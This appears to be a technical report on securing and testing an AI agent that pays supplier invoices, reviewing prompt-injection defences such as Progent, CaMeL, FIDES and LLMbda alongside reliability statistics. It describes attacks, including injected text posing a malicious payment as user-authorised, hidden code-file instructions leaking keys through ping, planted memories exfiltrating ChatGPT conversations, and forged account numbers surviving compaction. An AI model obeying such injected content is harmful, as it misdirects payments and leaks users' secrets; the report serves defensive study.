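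This theorem gives little protection if approval is careless. Progent lets the deployer reject all expansions, send them to a person or approve them all automatically. Rejecting them all would have left the invoice agent unable to pay, because it needed an expansion to do more than read the email. Approving them all would have let account 93 through. Sending them to a person may be practical, as only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, but that person has to recognise the bad one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not defend against attacks on the agent's text answers.

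In tests by Shi and colleagues, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Although the check is deterministic, an attack can still succeed if the generated rules allow the call it needs. An assessor therefore needs separate findings on enforcement and policy quality. Progent enforces the current policy, but tests are the only evidence that the policy is good.

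Those benchmark attacks were not designed to target Progent. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test and added an adaptive attack. Their injected text described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model writing the rules to permit it. The table shows the average attack success rate over three runs.

| Task group | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
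|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every injected instruction in the office tasks even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two groups of tasks. The researchers wrote a single attack template by hand, and they suspect its polite wording made the agent less likely to follow it. They did not try automatically optimised attacks, or attacks that use only calls the policy already permits. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops agent-security tools on the same principle. Shi and colleagues had reported a similar range, about 0.5% to 4.2%,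 for their adaptive attacks on a GPT-4o agent.

Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Most of this overhead would be unnecessary for the invoice agent. Progent generates rules because a general assistant gets a different task every time, but the invoice agent always has the same task, so its company can write three rules by hand and have people review them.

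### The specification gap

FORGE and Progent let an unsafe action through if the policy permits it, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge for FORGE. The specification gap is the difference between what a written policy permits and what people wanted it to permit.

The gap often begins with who writes the policy. In the invoice company, a developer working alone may miss a payment rule that every accountant takes for granted, while an accountant may not realise that the payment tool can pay the same order twice.

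A language model can translate the finance handbook into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that current systems usually don't validate the model's output, so nothing guarantees that the rules are correct. Ideally, the rules would allow exactly the actions the handbook allows in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this mechanically, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, "Pay suppliers no more than we ordered" doesn't specify whether a delivery charge counts as part of the order.

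Palumbo and colleagues suggest two checks on a translated policy. Coverage means that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and faithfulness means that every rule has a basis in the text. The amount rule above passes both checks as a translation of the handbook sentence, yet it has two holes. It allows the agent to pay an order for 1,450 euros twice, since each payment on its own stays within the total. It also allows one supplier to collect on another supplier's order, because nothing connects o with s. A better version closes both:

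```
Amount:  pay(s, o, k, x)  ⇒  supplier(o) = s  and  paid(o) + x ≤ total(o)
```

The fault was in the handbook, not the translation, because the handbook's author had left out two conditions that seemed too obvious to write down. The company could look for such omissions by running last year's invoices through the rules, including the known frauds and disputes, and examining every case where the result differs from the finance department's decision.

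An exact rule can also depend on a fact that is a guess. FORGE's airline policy forbids an agent from adding luggage to a booking unless the customer asked for it. Applying this rule is mechanical, but software first has to interpret the conversation to determine whether the customer asked. The three payment rules avoid this problem because they use only numbers from databases.

Even with the improved amount rule, a payment can satisfy every rule and still be wrong:

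| Wrong payment | Why the rules allow it | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The goods never arrived | The amount rule compares the invoice with the order, not with the delivery | A delivery record from the warehouse |
| A fraudster persuaded a clerk to change a supplier's account last week | The fraudster's account is now the registered one | A phone call to the supplier before any change |
| An employee ordered useless goods from a friend's company | Order, account and amount all match | A second signature on the order |

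The company could make each remedy another condition for payment. The monitor would then depend on the warehouse worker who records the delivery or the clerk who makes the phone call. More conditions also mean more false alarms. A 12-euro delivery charge can push a genuine invoice above its order total, and staff who must release such payments every day may ask the developers to loosen the rule.

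People who write rules can also misjudge what a tool does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands but not before running the network command "ping". Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and ping an internet address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

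### Whether authorisation survives a summary

When a conversation grows longer than a model can read at once, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) examines how compaction affects systems such as Progent that derive permissions from the user's request.

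Progent treats the latest user message as the request. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and each time the harness inserted the summary of the conversation as a user message. A system that derives its permissions from the latest user message would then treat that summary as if the user had written it.

In one experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account but contained no instruction to pay it. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived its policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with a stronger one. An agent working under this policy paid the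 attacker in 33 of 80 runs. When Progent derived the policy from the user's own messages, the policy never allowed payment to the attacker's account.

Progent's own integrations write a policy once per session, so a later summary cannot change the policy's starting point. In the experiments, Fei and colleagues instead had Progent write a new policy for each request, because under a fixed policy the agent completed the second task only 7 times out of 60, compared with 41 times under a new one. Fixing the policy does not remove the danger entirely, because Progent's own scripts apply updates from tool results without confirmation. In 8 of 80 sessions, these updates permitted payment to the attacker's account before any compaction.

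Better summaries solve only part of the problem. The strongest summarising models flagged nearly all injected instructions as suspicious, but they seldom flagged a false account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that sees only text and not who wrote it:

```
p(legitimate) − p(forged)  ≤  TV
```

The left side is the difference between the policy's probability of accepting an account from a legitimate record and its probability of accepting one from a forged record. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the system's input differs statistically between the two cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker imitates a real notice perfectly, TV is 0, and the system will accept the forgery as often as the real notice.

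Their remedy is to track authorship outside the text. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message unchanged through compaction. The model that writes the policy sees only these messages, while the agent continues to work from the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits no actions. In 40 attacked episodes, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks when the harness presented the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction. Fei and colleagues tested this on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial harness. It also cannot help when the user tells the agent to get the account number from a document, as in "pay whatever the notice says".

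The invoice agent's suppliers put their account numbers in documents, so the account rule checks the number against the register, not the invoice. Summarizing the conversation cannot weaken a rule that runs in the payment service and uses no input from the conversation. The payment service must also keep the day's running total, because a summary might omit a payment or misstate an amount.

### Proving effects in the world

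All the rules so far restrict what the agent does. The company cares more about what happens as a result, such as whether the money reaches a business that delivered printer parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper led by David Dalrymple, proposes to give AI systems guarantees about such effects. It sets out a research programme with three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment.
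- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The invoice agent's specification might be that at most one payment in 10,000 goes to someone who supplied nothing. The world model would have to cover forged invoices, careless clerks, changes to the register and delays at the bank.

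A proof about a model of the world fails when the model is wrong, and fraudsters succeed by doing what their victims did not expect. The paper responds that the world model needs only the detail that the specification and the setting require, and that where effects are uncertain, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, the company could assume that any email might be forged instead of predicting which ones are. But the verifier could then approve only a design that never relies on an email as evidence of delivery, and the guarantee would depend on the model of the warehouse.

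The specification is also hard to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that formal policy languages cannot capture words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. A specification about effects needs many more such words than a rule about account numbers does. The approach may therefore suit narrow tasks first, such as paying invoices, where "someone who supplied nothing" is far easier to define than "harm". A general-purpose assistant may be out of reach for a long time.

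Even in the narrow case, a bound of one in 10,000 depends on figures such as how often a fraudster gets a false account into the register. No proof can supply that figure, so the company would have to estimate it from past cases. The estimate would be least reliable for a fraud that nobody had tried before.

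## Robustness to attack: keep untrusted text from directing the agent

The account rule blocked the payment to account 93, but no payment rule would have stopped the same email from making the agent send another supplier's bank details to a stranger. The company therefore needs to know how often an email can direct the agent and how much damage that could do.

Some developers train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content, then measure how often it still obeys them. Others assume the model will sometimes obey, and secure the system around it so that obeying does little harm. A company can do both, but testing a trained model gives an attack success rate, while securing the system can give a guarantee under stated assumptions.

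### Training the model to resist

Besides training the model, developers can mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it (spotlighting), or have a second model screen incoming text for attacks. These defences are attractive for open-ended work, where nobody can list the permitted actions in advance, because they leave the agent's tools and tasks unchanged.

Many such defences looked nearly perfect until researchers attacked them with knowledge of how they worked. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and human attackers reached 100%. They also mention a detector, Attention Tracker, that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in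 another test, and all of them after a simple adaptation. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts, though these results do not prove that every model-level defence will fail.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers solved it by setting the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, not by getting better at spotting malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues argue that this remedy is not available inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. For example, the sentence "Please note our new bank details" on an invoice is both data and an instruction.

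Recent models can do much better, at least against a single attack attempt. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, obtained with an adaptive attack tool made by the company Gray Swan. The table compares those results with two calculations.

| Attempts | Measured attack success | If all attempts were independent | If 37% of scenarios never gave way |
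|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k. The measured rates are lower, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The last column assumes that attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. It fits the measured rates well, but those two numbers were chosen to match the rates at 1 and 100 attempts, so only the match at 10 attempts supports the explanation.

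Narisetty and colleagues say the model's probability of failure climbs "toward certainty". The three figures don't show that, since they also fit a model that resists some attacks indefinitely. However, a company cannot tell from an average whether its own agent is one of the hard targets, and anyone can send it a hundred emails at almost no cost. Results from coding tasks also may not apply to invoices. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the company should look up the rates for the version it uses, including those for repeated attempts, and then test its own agent.

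### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security should not rest on such rates alone. It analyses eleven published attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Devin AI. In one, a malicious document or website planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the Mac app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. The paper traces all eleven to data that flowed where it should not have. Six also involved an agent with more permissions than its task required, and three involved an action that went unchecked. The paper argues that established security principles could have prevented these attacks.

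This diagnosis is plausible, but the researchers made it after the fact and did not rebuild the products to repeat the attacks. Their classification also involves judgement. For example, they cite excessive permissions as a cause when discussing the ChatGPT attack, but not in their summary table.

One argument for the model-level approach is that models keep improving, while outside checks take engineering effort and reduce the number of tasks completed. The paper accepts that better models help but gives two reasons for not relying on them alone. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that authorises actions by interpreting them will sometimes misjudge what the user wanted. A model's behaviour can also change with the wording of its input, whereas a monitor applies the same written policy every time. Based on past failures, the paper also conjectures that persistent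 attackers will always get past model-based defences that try to separate instructions from data, though nobody has proved this.

The case for outside checks is strongest where a company can state exactly what it wants, as with account numbers, but it is weaker for forgeries that satisfy every rule. System-level defences have also had little of the testing that exposed weaknesses in other defences. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks. A deterministic check is probably harder to defeat than a trained detector, but an attacker may still find a harmful action that the policy allows.

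### Keeping the planner away from the email

In 2023, the developer Simon Willison proposed a design that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools and can only return values.

Suppose an email asks for 1,450 euros, gives the false account 93, and contains hidden text telling the agent to email the supplier register to a stranger. An invoice agent with two models could handle it as follows:

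1. The privileged model writes a plan before anyone opens the email: extract the invoice details, look up the order, pay, and confirm.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an order number, the amount and account 93. It cannot send the register to anyone, because it has no email tool.
3. The harness stores these values as variables. The privileged model works with names such as "account" and never sees what they contain.
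4. The harness puts the values into the planned payment and carries it out.

The register stays private, but the money goes to account 93. The design prevents the email from adding a step to the plan, but the email can still supply bad data to a step already in it.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how many attacks an agent can stop by planning its tool calls in advance. It uses the banking tasks in AgentDojo, which pair each of 16 user tasks with 9 attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call that a sensible plan for the user's task would not contain. In the other 47, as in the false account example, the planned steps are enough for the attack to succeed.

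### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented CaMeL, which adds information-flow control to the two models. The privileged model writes its plan as a program. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

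If the company's policy accepts only accounts from the register, a simplified plan could run like this:

```
invoice  = quarantined_model(email)          # tag: email
order    = look_up_order(invoice.number)
supplier = look_up_supplier(order.supplier)  # tag: register
pay(invoice.account, 1450)                   # 93: blocked
pay(supplier.account, 1450)                  # 07: allowed
```

In the last line, a strict tracker would also tag the register's answer as influenced by the email, because the email supplied the order number that led to the supplier. The company would have to declare that a lookup in the register makes an account trustworthy, an exception that security researchers call an endorsement. It is reasonable here because the sender can influence which registered supplier the agent looks up but cannot invent an account.

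According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Garby and colleagues found a much larger loss in task completion when they reran CaMeL on the banking tasks without attacks. It completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models when its policy checks were on, compared with 32 and 34 when they were off. These figures are imprecise because the runs cover only 16 different tasks, and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own. Still, a buyer can't safely assume that the loss will be seven percentage points.

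The same reruns suggest that planning in advance provided most of the protection. With the checks off, attackers succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished, compared with none of 588 with the checks on. These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, though, and an attacker who knew that the plan took its account number from the email might have succeeded much more often.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking:

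- When a program branches on a secret, CaMeL updates the tags of variables only in the branch that runs. A program can therefore leak the secret through a variable that it left unchanged.
- CaMeL restarts failed plans from ordinary software that its interpreter does not track. Whether a check blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.
- Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text makes it count as trusted. If the invoice plan built its payment request as text, account 93 could lose its tag.

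CaMeL's developers may have fixed these faults since. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, so an assessor should record its policy checks as "enforced, assuming the tags are right".

### FIDES: labelling the conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) takes a related approach with FIDES, a system that labels messages and tool results by trust and confidentiality. Before a sensitive tool call, FIDES checks whether the decision to make the call was based on trusted information.

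If the planning model reads the invoice email directly, FIDES treats the model's whole conversation as untrusted and blocks any payment it requests, even a correct one to account 07. To keep the conversation trusted, the harness can give the email to a quarantined model and store the answer in a variable that the planning model does not read. The account number in that variable remains untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted account still blocks a payment to it.

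FIDES makes an exception for answers with few possible values, because they give an attacker little influence. A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits. If a supplier has four open orders, the company could let the email select one of them, which gives its sender two bits of influence and no control over the account number. But two bits are enough to select the wrong order, so the number of bits does not measure the possible loss.

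Garby and colleagues note that FIDES, unlike CaMeL, has a noninterference theorem, but that the theorem covers only one fixed agent loop. By design, FIDES also doesn't track secrets that affect only which branch the agent takes. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. A company would be safer treating unlabeled data as untrusted, although a forgotten label would then block genuine payments.

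Newer designs make a separate decision for each field of a tool call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system that allows exactly one source to fill each field. The invoice company could assign the account field to the register and let the email fill only a reference field. The researchers replayed 3,746 recorded security-sensitive events, and the system's checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged all the sources into one trusted context, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested adaptive attacks.

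*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) similarly lets untrusted text serve as evidence, but a value from that text can fill a protected field, such as the recipient, only after trusted software has validated it for that field. In 400 test runs by a coding agent, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks. For the invoice agent, validation would mean finding the account in the register, which is in effect the same check as the account rule.

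### Noninterference and why it is too strict

The classical standard for information-flow control is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system satisfies it if any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to an outside observer. A version for trust requires that any two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs produce the same trusted results.

A useful invoice agent violates both versions. Suppose a supplier asks for 1,450 euros. The agent pays if the company's private order record shows 1,450, and queries the invoice if the record shows 1,200. The supplier can then infer from the agent's response whether the record matches the invoice. The agent also has to let an untrusted email influence which invoice it pays, whereas an agent that strictly satisfied both versions would have to ignore its incoming mail.

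A company can write exceptions, such as "suppliers may learn whether we accept their invoice", but each task needs a suitable set. Some researchers therefore use noninterference only as a point of comparison. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that they do not claim noninterference for their monitor, which blocks tool calls that could carry protected data or exceed the user's authority.

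The proofs for PACE establish narrower guarantees, and they apply to a different configuration from the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, so the proofs do not fully cover it. In a small adaptive test, attackers failed in all 30 attempts to make it exceed its authority, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

### The LLMbda calculus

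Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for the whole of LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and every operation passes the labels on. The conversation with the model has a label too, so if a program sends the model an untrusted email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does everything the model then writes. To keep the main conversation trusted, a program can copy it, let the model read the email in the copy, and then discard the copy. Programmers can therefore build the two-model design themselves or choose a different design.

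Language models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in the untrusted email, and let P and Q be the probabilities of their possible trusted results. If both runs always finish, P and Q are equal. Otherwise, the following bound holds:

```
TV(P, Q)  ≤  (stop(P) + stop(Q)) / 2
```

TV is the total variation distance, which we also used to measure how well an attacker could imitate a real notice. Stop is the probability that a run never delivers a result, such as when a check blocks it. If each run has a 2% chance of stopping, the probability of any trusted result can differ between runs by at most two percentage points. A malicious email can therefore prevent a payment, but it cannot redirect one that requires trusted inputs.

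The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, which covers every program in the language, including agents that run code written by the model. The theorems describe the same interpreter that calls the model. This narrows the gap between verified design and unverified code, a gap that weakens the guarantees of FORGE and of the kernel in *Right to History*.

LLMbda's explicit endorsement command limits how much the theorem protects the invoice company. Endorsing a value cancels its guarantee against untrusted influence, although a second theorem shows that secrets remain protected. In the paper's own agent, the model that writes the plan also decides what to endorse. It chooses before seeing any untrusted content, so an attacker cannot influence the choice, but the model can still endorse too much.

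On the banking tasks, this agent completed between 31 and 36 of 48 runs without attacks, depending on which of three models it used. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Removing endorsement lowered the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. The invoice agent would be open to the same attack if its instruction were "pay the account on the invoice". Information-flow control could only block all such payments or allow them all.

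### Relative security and the fence theorem

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent to avoid writing exceptions. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. Anything the reference agent reveals is a consequence of the task, so only additional leaks count against the real agent.

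In this definition, an agent leaks a pair of secrets if an attacker who sends the same input in two runs can tell from the agent's messages which secret it holds. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂:

```
agent leaks (s₁, s₂)  ⇒  reference agent leaks (s₁, s₂)
```

The attacker may send the reference agent a different message to obtain the same leak. Suppose the invoice agent tells suppliers on request when it will pay them. It is acceptable for an injected instruction to make the agent send a supplier its own payment date, because an honest question would have had the same effect, but not another supplier's bank details, which no honest question would reveal.

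Dongol points out a weakness in this definition. If an agent tells anyone whether a guessed account number is correct, an attacker with the right guess can tell any two account numbers apart, so the definition counts an injection that reveals the whole number as relatively secure. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret.

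A fence is a monitor that withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. By the fence theorem, an agent with a fence is relatively secure for any plan, provided that the monitor never gives the tools back. It also satisfies the stricter version of relative security. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real model attempts an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it and the reference agent waits, so the attacker sees the same messages from both.

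The fence's protection depends on when it takes effect. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its email tool, an injected instruction can first make it send the secret. If it gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected instruction can still make it send anything it remembers from earlier work.

The fence would have to withdraw the invoice agent's payment and email tools as soon as the agent opened an email, so the agent could never pay an invoice. Dongol proves a version for agents that work in a loop, in which the monitor returns the tools once a fresh session has erased everything the model retained from the email. The plan could store the order number, start a fresh session and then pay. This version also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

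The table sets out the conditions of both theorems.

| | LLMbda theorem | Fence theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Any program in the language, including agents that run code written by the model | Agents that follow a plan fixed before they read untrusted content |
| What it rules out | Untrusted inputs changing trusted results, and secrets changing public results, except by stopping the run | Leaks that the reference agent does not have |
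| Main assumptions | The developer labels every source correctly and puts a check before every sensitive tool; all data sources are part of the program | The monitor handles every call and every read; the attacker cannot see refusals; each injected instruction causes one call, on a schedule fixed in advance |
| Not covered | Untrusted influence through endorsed values | Harmful actions that leak nothing; agents whose model chooses every call; systems of several agents; tools whose replies depend on the request; leaks through timing |

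The fence theorem concerns what an attacker can learn, but the invoice company is mainly worried about what the agent might do. The theorem does not cover a payment to account 93, for example, because that payment leaks nothing. The schedule assumption also excludes a model that decides whether to obey after seeing a secret or the monitor's response, which a real model might do.

Dongol applies the same framework to spotlighting and finds that spotlighting fails with every possible marking. The framework lets the attacker choose how the model behaves, so the attacker can choose a model that ignores the marking. Marking text therefore guarantees nothing by itself, but only tests can show how often a real model would obey marked text.

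### A fixed plan for the invoice agent

The fence theorem does not apply to the invoice agent as the company has built it, because its model chooses every tool call. But ordinary invoices all need the same steps, so the company could have ordinary software carry them out:

1. A model without tools reads the email and returns an order number and an amount.
2. The software rejects the answer unless both values have the right format.
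3. It looks up the order, finds the supplier and takes the account from the register.
4. It pays if the payment rules allow it, and sends a standard confirmation to the supplier's registered address.

An email could then not add a tool call, supply an account number, or put its own text into the confirmation. The company could record these claims as enforced. The reading model could still return the wrong order number, and an attacker could use hidden text to cause this. The rate of such errors would remain a measured property, but the amount rule would limit the loss to the total of a real order.

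This system would hardly be an agent, because the model would no longer choose any actions. It would also have to pass unusual invoices, such as one that covers three orders, to a clerk. That trade-off may suit a company that gets 1,000 similar emails a month. A coding assistant that has to follow documentation it has just read could not work from such a fixed plan, so its deployer would have to rely more on measured attack rates and on limiting what the assistant can reach.

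## Robustness to ordinary error: measure how often the agent fails

The model that reads the invoices can return a wrong order number or amount even when nobody is attacking it. It may misread a poor scan, confuse two orders from the same supplier, or mistake the price before tax for the total. No current agent design comes with a proof that this won't happen, so the company has to run the agent many times and count the failures.

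### Why there is no proof

Proving that an agent does its task correctly would require an exact statement of the task and a way to derive the model's answer to any invoice. "Pay suppliers what we owe them" is not exact, and nobody can yet derive a large model's answers from the billions of numbers set in training. The LLMbda theorem avoids this difficulty because it limits only what an email can influence, so it would hold even for an agent that misread every invoice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists verification for rare events among the field's open problems.

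An agent that processes an invoice correctly once may still fail on the same invoice the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) switched off the deliberate randomness in models wherever the provider allowed it, but the agents' results still varied between identical runs. They attributed this to causes such as rounding differences that depend on server load.

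### Small errors over many steps

An ordinary invoice takes the agent five tool calls, but one that covers several orders might take 20 steps. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time:

```
0.995^20 ≈ 0.905
```

It would then fail on about one such invoice in ten. To get 99% of them right, it would need to be right 99.95% of the time at each step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the result. Real runs can fail less often than it predicts, because looking up the order may expose an amount the agent misread earlier. They can also fail more often, because an agent that has started on the wrong order may make further mistakes trying to reconcile it with the invoice. Measuring whole runs is therefore safer than multiplying step rates.

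### Average success and repeated success

The usual score, pass@1, is the average success rate on a single try. The benchmark τ-bench introduced a stricter one, pass^k, which is the probability that the agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. If the agent has a success rate of θ on a task and the tries are independent, then:

```
pass^k = θ^k
```

If tries are independent, an agent that handles a certain invoice correctly 95% of the time would get it right on all 20 tries only 36% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that real runs are often not independent.

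The similar-looking metric pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries. It suits a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep one that works, but not the company, which needs to pay each invoice correctly the first time.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Software compared the final database with the correct one, so any extra change counted as a failure. The table shows four of the 18 models tested.

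| Model | Average success | Solved on all 20 tries | Solved at least once | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks (48%) | 401 tasks (79%) | 106 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 tasks (25%) | 462 tasks (91%) | 45 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks (46%) | 360 tasks (71%) | 147 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks (13%) | 476 tasks (94%) | 31 tasks |

GPT-5.4 has a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, but there are far more tasks that Astra solves on every try. The company pays each invoice only once, so the average determines how many wrong payments to expect. Repeated tries show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that always fails on credit notes is easier to manage than one that fails on a random invoice in twenty, because the company can find the problem in testing and send credit notes to a clerk.

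Part of the drop over 20 tries may come from system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, which the researchers also counted as failures. If such errors affected 1% of runs, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 tries on only 82% of tasks.

### Rewordings and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks: 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions and with faults in the tools. To measure consistency, they averaged this score over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded:

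```
consistency = (2p − 1)²
```

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always solves it or never solves it, but only 0.36 if the agent solves it four times out of five. All the models had low consistency. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score also falls when an agent varies its steps or its costs, though the invoice company might not mind that as long as the payment is right.

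Variation in the arguments the agent gives its tools matters more. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests and scored the agents 0.87 out of 1 for calling the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for giving them the same arguments. Some of those differences are surely harmless, such as the wording of an email, but a difference in the invoice agent's arguments could change the amount.

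When requests were reworded with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, most leading models coped well on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of tools limits the damage from a misunderstanding, which would help the invoice agent, with its five tools. But they reworded the user's request, and the invoice agent's instructions never change, so the company would have to vary the invoices instead, for example by using "balance due" in place of "total" or writing the date in another format.

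Most models also scored close to the maximum when tools failed, but the test may have been gentle. It injected a fault into 20% of calls, and the published code then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. This leaves the agent to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls. In that code, a failed call also never takes effect, so the test cannot reproduce the double payment that can follow a timeout. The invoice company should test that case itself.

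### What 300 clean runs allow

Suppose the company tests the agent on 300 invoices and finds no errors. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that the test cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05   ⇒   p ≈ 0.01
```

The agent could therefore still fail on 1% of invoices, or 10 of the 1,000 it handles each month. At 2,000 euros each, that is 20,000 euros. The true rate may be much lower, but the test doesn't show it. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to one wrong invoice in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, or two and a half years of the company's mail. A single error in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

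The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test invoices are a fair sample of future ones. Running 30 invoices ten times each also makes 300 runs, but it says little about the thirty-first invoice. Li and colleagues split the uncertainty in an average score accordingly:

```
variance of the average = (B + W/N) / M
```

Here M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, B the variance between tasks, and W the average variance between runs of one task. Extra runs shrink only the W/N term, while extra tasks shrink the whole expression, so to estimate an average success rate, the company should spend most of its budget on different invoices. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also separates erratic agents from uncertain benchmarks.

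New kinds of invoice violate the second assumption. If credit notes start to make up 2% of the company's mail and the agent gets half of them wrong, they alone cause 10 errors a month. A test without credit notes would have missed all of these errors. Success in one kind of office work is also a poor guide to success in another. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of shop tasks but only 8% of car insurance tasks.

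Qi and colleagues recommend giving rare, costly cases extra weight in a test. The weighted result no longer estimates the average failure rate, so the company should report it separately. The company should also define which invoices the tests cover and send all others to a clerk. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the equivalent in safety engineering, where designers define the conditions in which a system may operate and a safe fallback for when those conditions are not met.

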